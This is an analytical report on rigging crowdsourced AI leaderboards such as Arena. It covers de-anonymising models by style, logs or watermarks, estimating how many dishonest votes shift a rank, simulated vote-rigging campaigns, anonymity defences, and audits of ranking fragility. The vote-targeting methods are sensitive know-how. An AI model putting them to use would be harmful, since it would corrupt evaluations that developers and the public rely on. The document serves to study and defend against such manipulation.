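Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Someone betting on which company will lead could still use this method to pick out that company's answers, but would waste many votes on its older models. The method would be of little use to someone promoting a new model from a small laboratory. Stories and articles are also longer and less constrained than many of the answers Arena's users see, so accuracy on the site may be lower.

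### Image models

Images are easier to trace than text. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 280 prompts from the image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Voters there can see the prompt but cannot choose it. The researchers gave each prompt to 22 models, made 30 images with each and converted every image into a list of numbers representing its content and style. They averaged the lists for each model, then attributed a new image to the model with the nearest average. This method identified the right model 91% of the time.

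The reported accuracy for spotting one chosen model was 99%. This is less impressive than it looks if that model makes one image in 22, because a detector that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time.

The method costs money because the voter has to generate new images for each prompt. Naseh and colleagues estimate that generating five images from every model, which gives 85% accuracy, costs about $5.40. The same set of images can be used to identify both models in a battle, but if 22 models appear equally often, the target is in only one battle in eleven. Each battle that includes the target therefore costs about $59 on average, which a company could easily afford but a fan probably would not pay.

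### Why developers recognise their own models more easily

A developer promoting its own image model can save most of that money by making comparison images with that model alone. Naseh and colleagues tested a detector built this way. It identified 68% of the developer's own images when it wrongly flagged 5% of other models' images, and 37% when it wrongly flagged 1%. Developers have much better options for recognising their own models' text.

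The simplest way for a developer to recognise its own model is to keep logs. If a leaderboard gets the model's answers from the developer's servers, the developer can store every answer and search for the one on the screen, as Huang and colleagues point out. A match several hundred words long leaves almost no doubt. The developer needs no special prompt and no data on other models. Logging doesn't work for an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, if another company runs it for the leaderboard.

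A developer without logs can run the displayed answer back through the model and check whether the model was likely to have chosen each word. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. The method caught 91% to 100% of the model's own answers and correctly rejected 87% to 90% of the others. At those rates, even if a new model wrote one in ten of the displayed answers, about half the answers flagged as its own would come from other models.

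A watermark, a slight statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's choice of words, could reduce the errors. The developer can test for it with a secret key. Readers don't notice it, and outsiders can't reliably detect it without the key. Huang and colleagues suggest that watermarking could bring accuracy to 100%, but they don't present this as a measured result. Developers have legitimate reasons to watermark text, such as labelling it as AI-generated, so finding a watermark would not show that a developer was cheating.

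An operator's own tests can show that outsiders are able to recognise a model. If the operator's detector scores poorly, the model's developer may still be able to recognise it, because the developer has logs and keys that the operator lacks.

### Protecting anonymity

The crudest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. When Huang and colleagues asked 22 models "Who are you?", each gave its own name or its maker's more than 90% of the time. Arena doesn't count votes on answers that name their model, but the person asking still learns the name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this question to link 64 unreleased models on Arena to 10 companies, and relied on Arena's rule to keep its test votes out of the ranking. Another 14 models remained unidentified. A filter for names can also miss indirect references, and it doesn't stop voters from recognising a model by its style.

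An operator could make all answers look alike before showing them. Modarres and colleagues tested this by stripping their answers in stages. Cutting the opening and closing words and removing all layout lowered identification accuracy from 81% to 72%. Putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation lowered it to 67%. When they also had a language model paraphrase the whole answer, accuracy was still 56%, more than four times the rate for guessing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that paraphrasing left accuracy about the same. Summarising the answers reduced it by more than 38%, but it stayed well above chance.

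The stronger treatments would also distort the ranking. Voters cannot fairly judge an answer without capitals or punctuation, and a vote on a paraphrase is partly a vote on the model that paraphrased it. A plain, uniform layout is more practical, but it removes only a small part of the signal that identifies a model, and it hides formatting that voters may reasonably value. Style control, which Arena already uses, adjusts the scores after people have voted, so it does not hide a model's identity from voters.

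Leaderboards for image models face the same problem. Naseh and colleagues made small changes to each image to confuse a detector that identifies which model made it, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. Larger changes lowered it to 54% and then 46%, but were easier for voters to see. Attempts to undo the smallest changes did not restore the detector's accuracy. However, the defence takes a lot of computation, because for each image the platform has to make another with every other model on the leaderboard. According to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), a deeper difficulty is that the visual traits that make a model attractive also identify it.

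Arena could also stop showing the models' names after each vote, or show them later. Huang and colleagues did not propose this defence, but it would probably protect unreleased models more than public ones. Each reveal gives the voter two labelled answers for training a detector and confirms whether their last guess was right. Anyone can buy labelled answers from a public model's developer, but for an unreleased model, the reveal may be the only source outsiders have. Even a codename shows which answers came from the same model. A voter could collect 50 labelled answers in about 250 battles if the model produces one answer in ten, or in about 4,750 if it produces one in 190.

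If Arena delayed revealing model names by a week, voters could still build a detector, but perhaps too late to influence the rankings for a launch or a bet. However, seeing the names is part of the reward for voting, and if the delay made people stop voting, each dishonest vote would count for more. Arena could limit that loss by withholding only the names of unreleased models, but voters could then infer from a missing name that one of a handful of new models had written the answer.

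## Estimating how many dishonest votes change a rank

A voter who can recognise a model must still cast enough votes to change its rank. The number needed depends mostly on how many votes the model already has, and a short calculation gives a usable estimate.

Take a model that has won half of its *n* votes and add *k* dishonest wins. It now has *n*/2 + *k* wins from *n* + *k* votes, so its win rate has gone up by *k* / 2(*n* + *k*). Near an even record, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 6.95 rating points, which gives

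rise in score ≈ 347*k* / (*n* + *k*) rating points

Closing a gap of *D* points takes about *nD* / (347 − *D*) dishonest votes, where *n* is the number of votes the model already has. A 10-point gap takes about 90 votes if the model has 3,000 and about 1,480 if it has 50,000, which is 3% of its existing votes in both cases.

The standard error of a score is 347 / √*n* points, so about √*n* dishonest votes shift a score by one standard error.

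| Votes the model already has | Votes that shift it by one standard error | Votes that close a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 55 | 89 |
| 20,000 | 141 | 593 |
| 50,000 | 224 | 1,482 |

A larger pool of votes makes a fixed gap in score harder to close, because the number of dishonest votes needed grows in proportion to the pool. The number needed to shift a score by one standard error grows only with the square root of the pool. A pool of 50,000 votes is a hundred times the size of a pool of 500, but shifting the score by one standard error takes only ten times as many dishonest votes.

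Shifting a model's score by one standard error matters a great deal to a bettor. Suppose a new model will have 2,000 honest votes when the bet settles and is as good as the leader, whose score has almost no uncertainty. Without dishonest votes, the new model finishes ahead half the time. Adding 45 dishonest votes in its favor raises its score by about one standard error, and it then finishes ahead about 84% of the time. With 90, that rises to about 97%.

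### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the other models' scores stay fixed, that every vote has full weight and that opponents are about as strong as the target. A vote for the target against the rival just above it narrows the gap more than the formula predicts, because it raises the target's score and lowers the rival's. Votes on rarely shown pairs also count for more on leaderboards that give those pairs extra weight.

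The number of votes needed also depends on the model's win rate. If a model wins a share *p* of its *n* battles, a small number *k* of extra wins raises its score by about 174*k* / (*np*) points. A model that wins 70% of the time therefore needs 40% more votes than one that wins half its battles, and a model that wins 30% needs 40% fewer, because a win is more surprising for a weak model. The effect reverses for votes against a model, so a strong model's score is easier to lower than to raise.

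Changing an existing vote from a loss to a win counts about twice as much as adding a new win, since it also removes a loss. An outsider can't normally do this, but someone with access to the vote records could.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) offers a simple check on the arithmetic. In a finished set of battles between two models, the trailing model draws level once it receives forged wins equal to the leader's wins minus the leader's losses. In 1.8 million public Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 3 Opus 6,470 times and won 69 more battles than it lost, so 69 forged wins would level the pair. The formula gives 70 for the corresponding lead of 3.7 points. Llama 3 70B won 2,287 more battles than it lost in 14,858 against Llama 3 8B, so levelling that pair would take more than thirty times as many forged wins.

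Khosravi and Huo also tested how forged votes affect error bars. For each of three pairs with 6,089 to 6,470 battles, they promoted the slightly worse model in 1,000 replays. An ordinary 95% interval, recomputed every 50 votes, wrongly showed that model to be better in 7% of replays without rigging, 40% with a burst of 100 forged votes, and practically all with 400. This roughly matches the square-root rule, since the half-width of the interval equals about 155 votes and erasing the model's real deficit takes another 70 to 150.

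Their alternative is to publish a tolerance with each claim that one model beats another. If the number of corrupted votes doesn't exceed the tolerance, the claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. For GPT-4o over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged as a single pair with 5,868 battles, the tolerance was 53 forged votes or 26 changed ones. Clearly separated pairs tolerated up to about 2,000 forged votes. For the closest pairs, no claim could be certified, because chance could explain the lead even if every vote was honest. These figures concern direct battles between two models. A leaderboard also uses each model's battles with all the others, which provides more data but also gives dishonest voters more battles to corrupt.

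### Votes cast and prompts submitted

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang and colleagues, reports the largest simulation of target-only voting. It used a simulation platform supplied by Arena and 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy and voted only when the target seemed to be on the screen. The researchers refitted all the scores after every 1,000 interactions and recorded when the target reached the desired rank.

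Six of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes each. The exceptions were raising GPT-4o mini from fourth to third, which took 1,236, and lowering GPT-4o from third to fourth, which took 3,125. GPT-4o had 77,509 votes, by far the most of the five. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, while raising the lowest-ranked model, Llama 13B, by four places took 381.

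These results can also be used to check the formula. The researchers closed each gap twice, once with votes for the lower model and once with votes against the upper one. If the formula were exact, both vote counts would imply the same gap.

| Neighbouring places | Gap implied by votes for the lower model | Gap implied by votes against the upper model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
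| 2 and 3 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| 3 and 4 | 20.9 points | 13.5 points |
| 4 and 5 | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |

The pairs of estimates agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough to tell whether changing a rank would take fifty dishonest votes or five thousand, but not to set a precise safety margin.

Models at the bottom of the table took fewer dishonest votes to move, mainly because they had fewer votes to begin with. The 381 votes added for Llama 13B were 16% of the 2,443 it already had, whereas the 3,127 added for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only 7% of its 47,703. Scores at the bottom can also be close together, and 1,304 votes moved Llama 13B up 50 places.

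These campaigns require many more interactions than votes because the target model appears in only a small share of battles. The 3,127 votes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 206,000 interactions, and the 381 for Llama 13B took 24,000, or roughly one vote per 65 interactions. If each battle draws two of the 129 models evenly, a given model appears on average once in every 64.5 battles. In the other 63 or 64, the attacker still has to submit a prompt and read two answers before leaving without voting.

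Recognition mistakes probably add to the number of votes an operator could see. If the attacker wrongly identifies the target in 5% of the battles without it, 206,000 interactions would include about 10,000 mistaken votes, three times the reported total. The reported totals seem to exclude these votes, since they match the number of battles in which the target actually appeared. Mistaken votes have little effect on the target's rank because they are spread across many models, but they would still appear in the operator's logs. A campaign described as 3,127 votes might appear there as 13,000 or more, compared with 3.5 votes for the average user in the data.

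Other choices made less difference. Reducing accuracy from 100% to 90% raised the number of votes needed to lift Llama 13B by 50 places from 1,246 to 1,383, and the number of interactions from 80,000 to 100,000. Voting at random or declaring a tie when the target was absent, instead of doing nothing, changed by at most 7% the number of interactions needed to move Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place.

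The target appears much more often on boards with few models. The next table applies the formula to three of the boards described earlier, assuming even pairing and perfect recognition.

| Board in 2026 | Models | Votes for the model | Votes to close a 10-point gap | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, rank 70 | 366 | 8,173 | 242 | 44,300 |
| Text-to-video, rank 2 | 39 | 6,266 | 186 | 3,600 |
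| Web development, rank 3 | 34 | 1,691 | 50 | 850 |

Changing the web development model's rank takes about a fifth as many dishonest votes as changing the text model's, but only a fiftieth as many battles. If the platform showed a new model in one of every five battles, as Arena apparently did in October 2024, attackers could cast 50 dishonest votes on it in about 250 battles, which 25 people could complete with ten prompts each.

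On a large board, too, a new model's rank can be changed with far fewer dishonest votes than an average model's. On Arena's text board in November 2026, seven points separated first place from second. Closing that gap for a model with the average 43,000 votes would take about 880 dishonest votes. If the board drew its 427 models evenly, an attacker would need about 190,000 battles to cast them. A new model with 2,000 votes would need only 41 dishonest votes, which would take about 200 battles if the model appeared in one out of five.

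### Voting when the target is absent

Because all the scores are fitted together, omnipresent voting can use battles that don't include the target, which a target-only voter doesn't use. If the target ranks just below a rival, and the rival is matched against a weaker model, a vote for the weaker model lowers the rival's score and brings the target closer to overtaking it.

A vote can help the target even when neither it nor its rival is in the battle. If model X gains a win over model Y, X's score rises and Y's falls. The target's past wins over X now count as wins over a stronger opponent, which raises the target's score a little, while its past results against Y now lower it. The net effect depends on how often the target has faced each model. One such vote has a tiny effect, but an attacker can cast one in almost every battle.

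Min and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured the gain on about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. They first ran an idealised test in which the attacker knew both models' names in every battle and nobody else was voting. They tried two versions of omnipresent voting, one that needed the complete record of past votes and one that used only the public scores. With 20,000 new votes, both versions raised six target models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for target-only voting.

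The comparison depends on what counts as a vote. Min and colleagues count every new battle as a vote, even when a target-only voter abstains, so their votes correspond to interactions in the study by Huang and colleagues. Of 20,000 battles, only about 310 would include a given target. The target-only attacker voted only in those and gained five places, or about 62 votes per place. The omnipresent attacker cast up to 20,000 votes to gain ten places, or up to 2,000 per place. Omnipresent voting therefore needs fewer prompts per place gained but leaves far more votes for an operator to examine.

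The gains grew with the size of the campaign. Omnipresent voting raised the targets by five places at 5,000 battles and by about 22 at 50,000. Target-only voting with abstention raised them by one place at 5,000 battles and by about 13 at 50,000.

Most of the six targets ranked well below the top, in a range where neighbouring scores are close and pools are smaller. When the researchers repeated the test on 22 other models, many of them higher up, omnipresent voting raised a model by only about two places on average, and target-only voting by about one. GPT-4o mini, in fourth place, did not move under any strategy. Later papers have tended to repeat the more alarming finding. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes the result as a few hundred votes significantly changing the top of the ranking. The original paper's abstract also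 mentions hundreds of votes, but its table of average gains starts at 5,000 votes, and the gains among top models were small even with 20,000.

### The same methods with less information

Min and colleagues then removed the attacker's advantages one at a time.

| Condition, with 20,000 battles | Omnipresent voting | Target-only voting with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Names known, even pairing, no other voters | +10 places | +5 places |
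| Names hidden in half of the battles | +4 to +6 | +2 |
| Target shown at 30% of its normal rate | +6 to +7 | +1 |
| Target never shown | +5 to +6 | 0 |
| 100,000 honest votes arrive as well | +8 to +10 | +4 |

Hiding the target model from a suspicious voter would stop target-only voting but only halve the gain from omnipresent voting. Losing the ability to recognise models made both strategies less effective.

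Honest votes have little effect here because they are few compared with the existing pool. Spread over 129 models, 100,000 new votes add about 1,550 to each model, which already has nearly 24,000 on average. That dilutes the false votes by about 6%. On a board with few existing votes, honest votes can dilute a campaign much faster. Ninety false votes lift a model with 3,000 votes by 10 points, but by only 1.6 points once it has 20,000 honest votes. A false lead at launch may therefore disappear within weeks.

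The most realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 English votes, or about 1,800 per model. The attacker had to recognise the models with a trained classifier and didn't know how the platform chose pairs. Omnipresent voting gained about five places with the full vote history and about three with public scores alone. Target-only voting gained just under two, even though the researchers assumed perfect recognition for it. An outsider without the vote history would therefore have gained only about one place more from omnipresent voting than from target-only voting. Much of the larger advantage with the full history came from one model, Vicuna 7B, which rose nine places while the other three rose between two and six.

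On a version of the ranking that adjusts scores for answer length, omnipresent voting still raised the four models by about four places on average, and Vicuna 7B rose by up to 13.

Later work has reduced the number of battles further, and how a voter chooses among battles seems to matter more than small improvements in recognition. Cho and Kim found that their more accurate recognition method needed about 19% fewer interactions than older ones. They also found that voting against the target's competitors as well as for the target needed about 70% fewer interactions than voting only for the target. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, chose each vote by its influence score, an estimate of how much one vote changes a chosen result, here the gap between the target and the next model. Across several datasets,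 including basketball and tennis results, moving a competitor across a chosen rank took about 74 actions with this method and 92 with the omnipresent method. Each run showed the attacker at most 120 battles, so the comparison covers only short campaigns.

### Careless, arbitrary and hostile votes in a small dataset

The experiments above add dishonest votes to a full record. Zhao and colleagues instead asked what happens if some of the votes already in a record are bad. They used 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as the true one and tracked three models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The models averaged fewer than 2,000 votes each, which is low for Arena's text board.

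One experiment replaced a share of the votes with random ones to imitate careless voters. At 10%, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st. Random votes favour no model on average, but any particular batch will help some models and hurt others, and this can shift a model several places in the middle of a ranking, where scores are close together. The published table gives one rank per setting, with no range over repeated draws, so another batch might have moved different models.

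For hostile votes, they ran a target-only strategy on a share of the battles.

| Model | Original rank | 1% hostile | 5% hostile | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 36 | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise this as a shift of more than four places for every model at 10%, but Llama 2 7B moved exactly four. The ranks for Llama 2 13B imply a gain of 11 places, but the paper reports nine. At 1%, Llama 2 7B fell two places despite the campaign in its favour.

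Ten per cent of the votes on Arena's text board would be more than 900,000. In this dataset, it was about 5,500 battles. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of all battles, so on average each would have appeared in fewer than 200 of those 5,500. The researchers chose 10% because platforms show new models more often, which makes it easier for a developer to supply a large share of a new model's votes. The figure is therefore a reasonable warning for newly launched models and small boards, but a poor guide for an established model with 50,000 votes.

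Arbitrary votes come from people who try to judge fairly but face a question with no clear answer. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated each answer's thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from slightly below 0 to about 0.25. It was low even when one model was much stronger than the other, though somewhat higher on average than for closely matched models.

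The researchers don't regard arbitrary votes as noise to discard, since frequent disagreement about two answers suggests that they are similarly good. But because honest voters also disagree, an operator cannot measure the number of careless or hostile votes by counting disagreements. A dishonest voter who asks open-ended questions will look like someone with unusual tastes. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of careless votes on Arena, so the 10% in the random-vote experiment is also an assumption.

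### From a simulated board to a defended one

These estimates count only the votes included in the fit. A live platform discards some votes, so a campaign has to cast more. If filters remove four out of five dishonest votes, closing a 10-point gap at *n* = 3,000 takes 450 votes instead of 90. Outsiders don't know the real share removed, and it probably varies with the method, since filters should catch one account voting hundreds of times more easily than fifty people voting twice. Huang and colleagues say their result of roughly a thousand votes applies to a platform without bot protection or other defences, but summaries often omit this condition.

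The only test on the live site was small and dates from October 2024, when Zhao and colleagues sent Arena their 100 queries. Their program also voted on the answers, choosing "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena accepted the votes despite using two bot-detection services. The test doesn't show whether Arena later removed them from its calculations, or whether it would have noticed a hundred votes for the same model.

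The simulations could also understate the risk of manipulation. They mostly draw pairs evenly from an established list of models, but a real campaign could wait until the target model launches, when it has few votes and appears in many battles. They also treat the attacker as one voter with one method. A group whose members vote honestly most of the time would need more battles, but might lose fewer votes to the filters.

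The formula doesn't account for votes removed by filtering, and only the operator can measure what share of a campaign's votes remains. Arena or a smaller site could do this by adding simulated campaigns to a copy of its vote log, running its filters and refitting the scores. Dividing the formula's estimate by the remaining share would then give the number of votes an attacker has to cast.

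## Auditing a published ranking for fragility

Anyone with a ranking's vote records can test its data-dropping robustness by searching for a small set of votes whose removal would change a rank. The test requires no assumptions about an attacker and can reveal a fragile rank even when every vote is honest.

The main method comes from *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, by Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM. They adapted a technique that statisticians use to check whether a published finding depends on a few data points. (Jenny Huang is not the Huang who led the simulations of target-only voting.)

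### The audit step by step

A ranking built from *N* votes is top-*k* robust at level α if removing α*N* or fewer votes cannot change which models are in the top *k*. With *k* = 1, the audit tests whether the first-place model can be displaced. With *k* = 5, it tests whether any model can be pushed out of the top five, regardless of changes in order within that group.

An auditor who may remove 0.1% of 57,477 votes can remove up to 57. There are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes, too many to try. The audit therefore uses an approximation to pick a promising set, then checks that set exactly.

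1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes, using the platform's own rules for ties and weights.
2. Choose a rank boundary, such as the one between first and second place, and start with the two models closest in score on either side of it.
3. Compute every vote's influence score for the gap between the two models.
4. Select the votes that do most to keep the upper model ahead, up to the allowed number, and add their influence scores to predict the gap without them.
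5. Remove those votes and refit all the scores.
6. Check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, move to the next-closest pair across the boundary.

A top-five audit of 64 models may have to check as many as 5 × 59 = 295 pairs, but it can stop at the first pair whose order reverses. Jenny Huang and colleagues tested both first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer.

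The influence score measures how the gap would respond if a vote counted for slightly more or less. For a vote on models *i* and *j*, its influence on the gap between models A and B is

influence = (e_A − e_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (e_i − e_j) × (y − p)

Here *y* is 1 if model *i* won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is the probability that *i* wins under the fitted scores. Each *e* is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the named model. *H* is a matrix that records how much evidence the votes provide about each model and pair. Removing the vote changes the gap by roughly minus the vote's influence. *Dropping Just a Handful* prints the formula with an extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which does not belong in the derivative and would make upsets look less influential than they are. Oyarhoseini and colleagues give the formula without it.

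The audit tends to select upsets, because removing an upset changes a model's score more than removing an expected result. If a model has *n* votes, mostly against opponents of its own strength, removing one loss raises its score by about 695*p* / *n* points, where *p* was its chance of winning that battle. With 2,000 votes, removing a loss to an equal adds 0.17 points, and removing a loss to a model it had a 90% chance of beating adds 0.31. The audit also tends to select direct battles between the two models being compared, because removing one changes both scores.

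### Why a failure is certain and a pass is not

When the audit finds a failure, it also identifies the votes responsible. Anyone with the data can check the result without relying on the approximation by deleting those votes and refitting the scores. Jenny Huang and colleagues did this for nine datasets, and removing the selected votes changed first place in all nine.

A pass means only that the search found no small set of votes whose removal changes the order. The method adds up the effects of removing individual votes, assuming that each effect stays the same when other votes are removed. But votes can mask one another, so removing several together can have a large effect even if none looks important alone.

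Even without masking, the approximation can be poor when there are few votes. For example, if a model has won 10 of its 20 battles against equal opponents, adding up the influence scores suggests that removing five losses would raise it by 87 points. The actual increase would be 120 points, because the model would then have won 10 of 15. If the next model up is 100 points ahead, an audit that refits only when the estimate predicts a reversal would miss this reversal.

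The published procedure refits only in that case by default, but users can choose to refit every time. Refitting is quick on a small board, so there is little reason not to do it every time. An auditor can also remove the most influential vote, refit, recompute the scores and repeat, which catches some masked sets. An operator reporting a pass should therefore say how many votes the audit tried removing and by what method, instead of just calling the ranking robust.

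### The two votes that decided first place

In their best-known result, Jenny Huang and colleagues removed two votes (0.0035%) from a public Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models. This moved GPT-4-0125-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same OpenAI model. The paper is inconsistent about which version originally led, but GPT-4-0125-preview lost both of the removed votes, so removing them could only have helped it.

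In the first battle, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install. The user preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, ranked 22nd, to the one from GPT-4-0125, although Vicuna-13B's answer broke off before the end. In the second, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, to GPT-4-0125's. Many of StripedHyena-Nous-7B's suggestions, such as chatbots and recommendation systems, had little to do with C++. When the researchers gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it favoured GPT-4-0125 each time and rated the answers easy to tell apart.

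Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggested in MIT News' *Study*, published in February 2026, that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. The votes are not evidence of manipulation, because any dataset of this size contains many upsets and the audit selects those that most affect the ranking. Removing these two votes because they decide the result would let the auditor choose the winner, and other small sets of votes might have the same effect.

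The gap between the two models was so small that they were tied by ordinary statistical standards. If GPT-4-0125 had around 2,000 votes, removing two upsets would have raised its score by less than a point, compared with a standard error of about eight.

The treatment of ties alone changed the leader. An earlier version of the paper discarded all tied votes, leaving 39,716. GPT-4-0125 then came first, and putting GPT-4-1106 ahead took removing nine votes. An auditor who handles ties differently from the platform is therefore auditing a different ranking. The two versions are also easy to mix up, and MIT News compares the two-vote result, which includes ties, with a figure for another dataset that was calculated without them.

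Losing random votes does much less harm to a ranking than losing targeted ones. Jenny Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. When they removed 0.1%, the leader stayed first in 97% of trials. In the other eight datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

### Dropping, flipping and adding votes

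Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the audit beyond dropping votes to flipping them (reversing the recorded winner) and adding new ones. The table gives the fewest changes each research team found that would replace the leader. The NBA and tennis results are included for comparison.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Drops, Jenny Huang and colleagues | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Additions |
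|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by AI | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

As expected, changing the leader usually took about half as many flips as drops. For additions, the table shows the version in which the auditor chose both the pair of models and the winner. In another version, the auditor chose only the pair, and the higher-rated model always won. Adding nine such battles still changed the leader in the Arena data. A platform could therefore change the leader in a close race through its choice of pairings, even if the higher-rated model won every added battle.

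A board marked "None found" may still be vulnerable to added votes. The search stopped at 5% of the dataset and seems to have added each possible battle at most once, whereas an attacker could cast the same kind of vote repeatedly. MT-bench, a fixed set of test questions, covers six models, which makes 15 pairs and 30 possible results, so the search probably ran out of candidates well before its limit of 168 additions.

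The two teams report the same number of drops for three datasets and different numbers for the other four. Both give ties the same weight, so ties don't explain the difference. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest set of drops that causes a reversal, so each count is an upper limit. If both teams fitted the same scores to the same data, a confirmed reversal with two drops means that five were more than necessary.

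The WebDev result of 179 drops looks like a failed search. Twelve flips were enough for a reversal on the same data, and elsewhere a reversal took at most about twice as many drops as flips. Jenny Huang and colleagues' count of 18 fits that pattern. Oyarhoseini and colleagues do not explain the anomaly, but one possible cause is a correction they applied to drops and not to flips, which increases the estimated influence of votes that the fit depends on heavily. In a dataset with few battles between some models, that correction could rank the wrong votes as most influential.

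They also tried a stricter test in which the lower model had to finish far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. For each dataset they chose a boundary where the two models were close. On the Arena data, at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, two drops were enough to reverse the order and 19 to separate the intervals. For flips, the counts were one and 12. Across the datasets, the stricter test required about 13 times as many changes on average, but for drops alone the ratio was about 5 on MT-bench and 114 on WebDev Arena, where the search for drops again did badly.

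A few changes can therefore alter the displayed order, but it takes considerably more to make the new order look statistically secure. Even so, 19 votes is a small number to change for anyone with access to the records.

### How spacing between models drives the result

MT-bench appears far more robust than Chatbot Arena, since changing its first-place model requires removing 92 votes rather than two. Its voters were mostly graduate students, and its questions were designed to test reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Jenny Huang and colleagues suggest that skilled judges and better prompts make the ranking more stable.

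Their own results point at least as strongly to the spacing between models. MT-bench had fewer votes per model than the Arena dataset, about 1,100 compared with 1,800. When a language model replaced the human judges in the earlier analysis without ties, changing the leader still took 27 of 2,180 votes on MT-bench, compared with four of 34,297 on Arena. Since the difference remained without the experts, their skill cannot be the whole explanation. The prompts may still have made MT-bench harder to manipulate by producing more decisive wins.

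Another test widened the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. When the researchers removed every battle involving GPT-4-1106 from the Arena data, overturning the leader took 38 votes instead of two. When they removed every battle involving the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. The voters and prompts still came from the same platform.

Spacing also explains why a ranking can be fragile at one boundary and firm at another, which an audit of first place alone would not reveal. In the Arena data, changing the top three took 29 drops, changing the top five took three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took one.

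In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared how different groups of honest people judge the same answers. One dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On a similar part of MT-bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of cases. In both datasets, however, the two groups produced identical rankings of the six models.

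Jha shows that those rankings were identical largely because they covered so few models, which makes them weak evidence that it hardly matters who votes. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically changed the difference between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring MultiPref models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha then calculated what would happen if more models were spaced evenly across the same total range. The chance for each pair below is based on those figures and assumes that shifts in win rate follow a bell curve.

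| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 percentage points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 percentage points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 percentage points | 34% | 99.97% |

The groups disagree by the same amount in every row, and only the number of models and their spacing change. Models on real leaderboards often cluster more tightly than this, which makes swaps more likely.

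The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Jha supports the 28% figure by resampling the real MultiPref data, which gave almost the same result. But the real models are not evenly spaced, and Jha puts the chance of a swap between the closest pair alone at 38%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one pair swaps must be at least 38%, so the close match is at least partly a coincidence.

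Near a 50% win rate, a difference of 2.6 percentage points corresponds to about 18 rating points. On Arena's text board in November 2026, the models in fifth to tenth place were all within six points of one another. If a change in the mix of voters shifted Arena's scores by around 18 points, some of those six models would almost certainly change places, even without any dishonest votes.

### What the counts mean for manipulation

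A low drop count shows that the order depends on very little evidence, but not that an outsider could change it with the same number of votes, since outsiders can add votes but cannot delete the ones they choose. The count for additions is closer to a real attack, but it still assumes that the attacker can pick the battles. On a board that draws 64 models evenly, casting nine votes on a given model would take about 290 battles. The attacker would probably need more than nine votes, because most of the battles that included the model would be less useful than the ones the audit selected.

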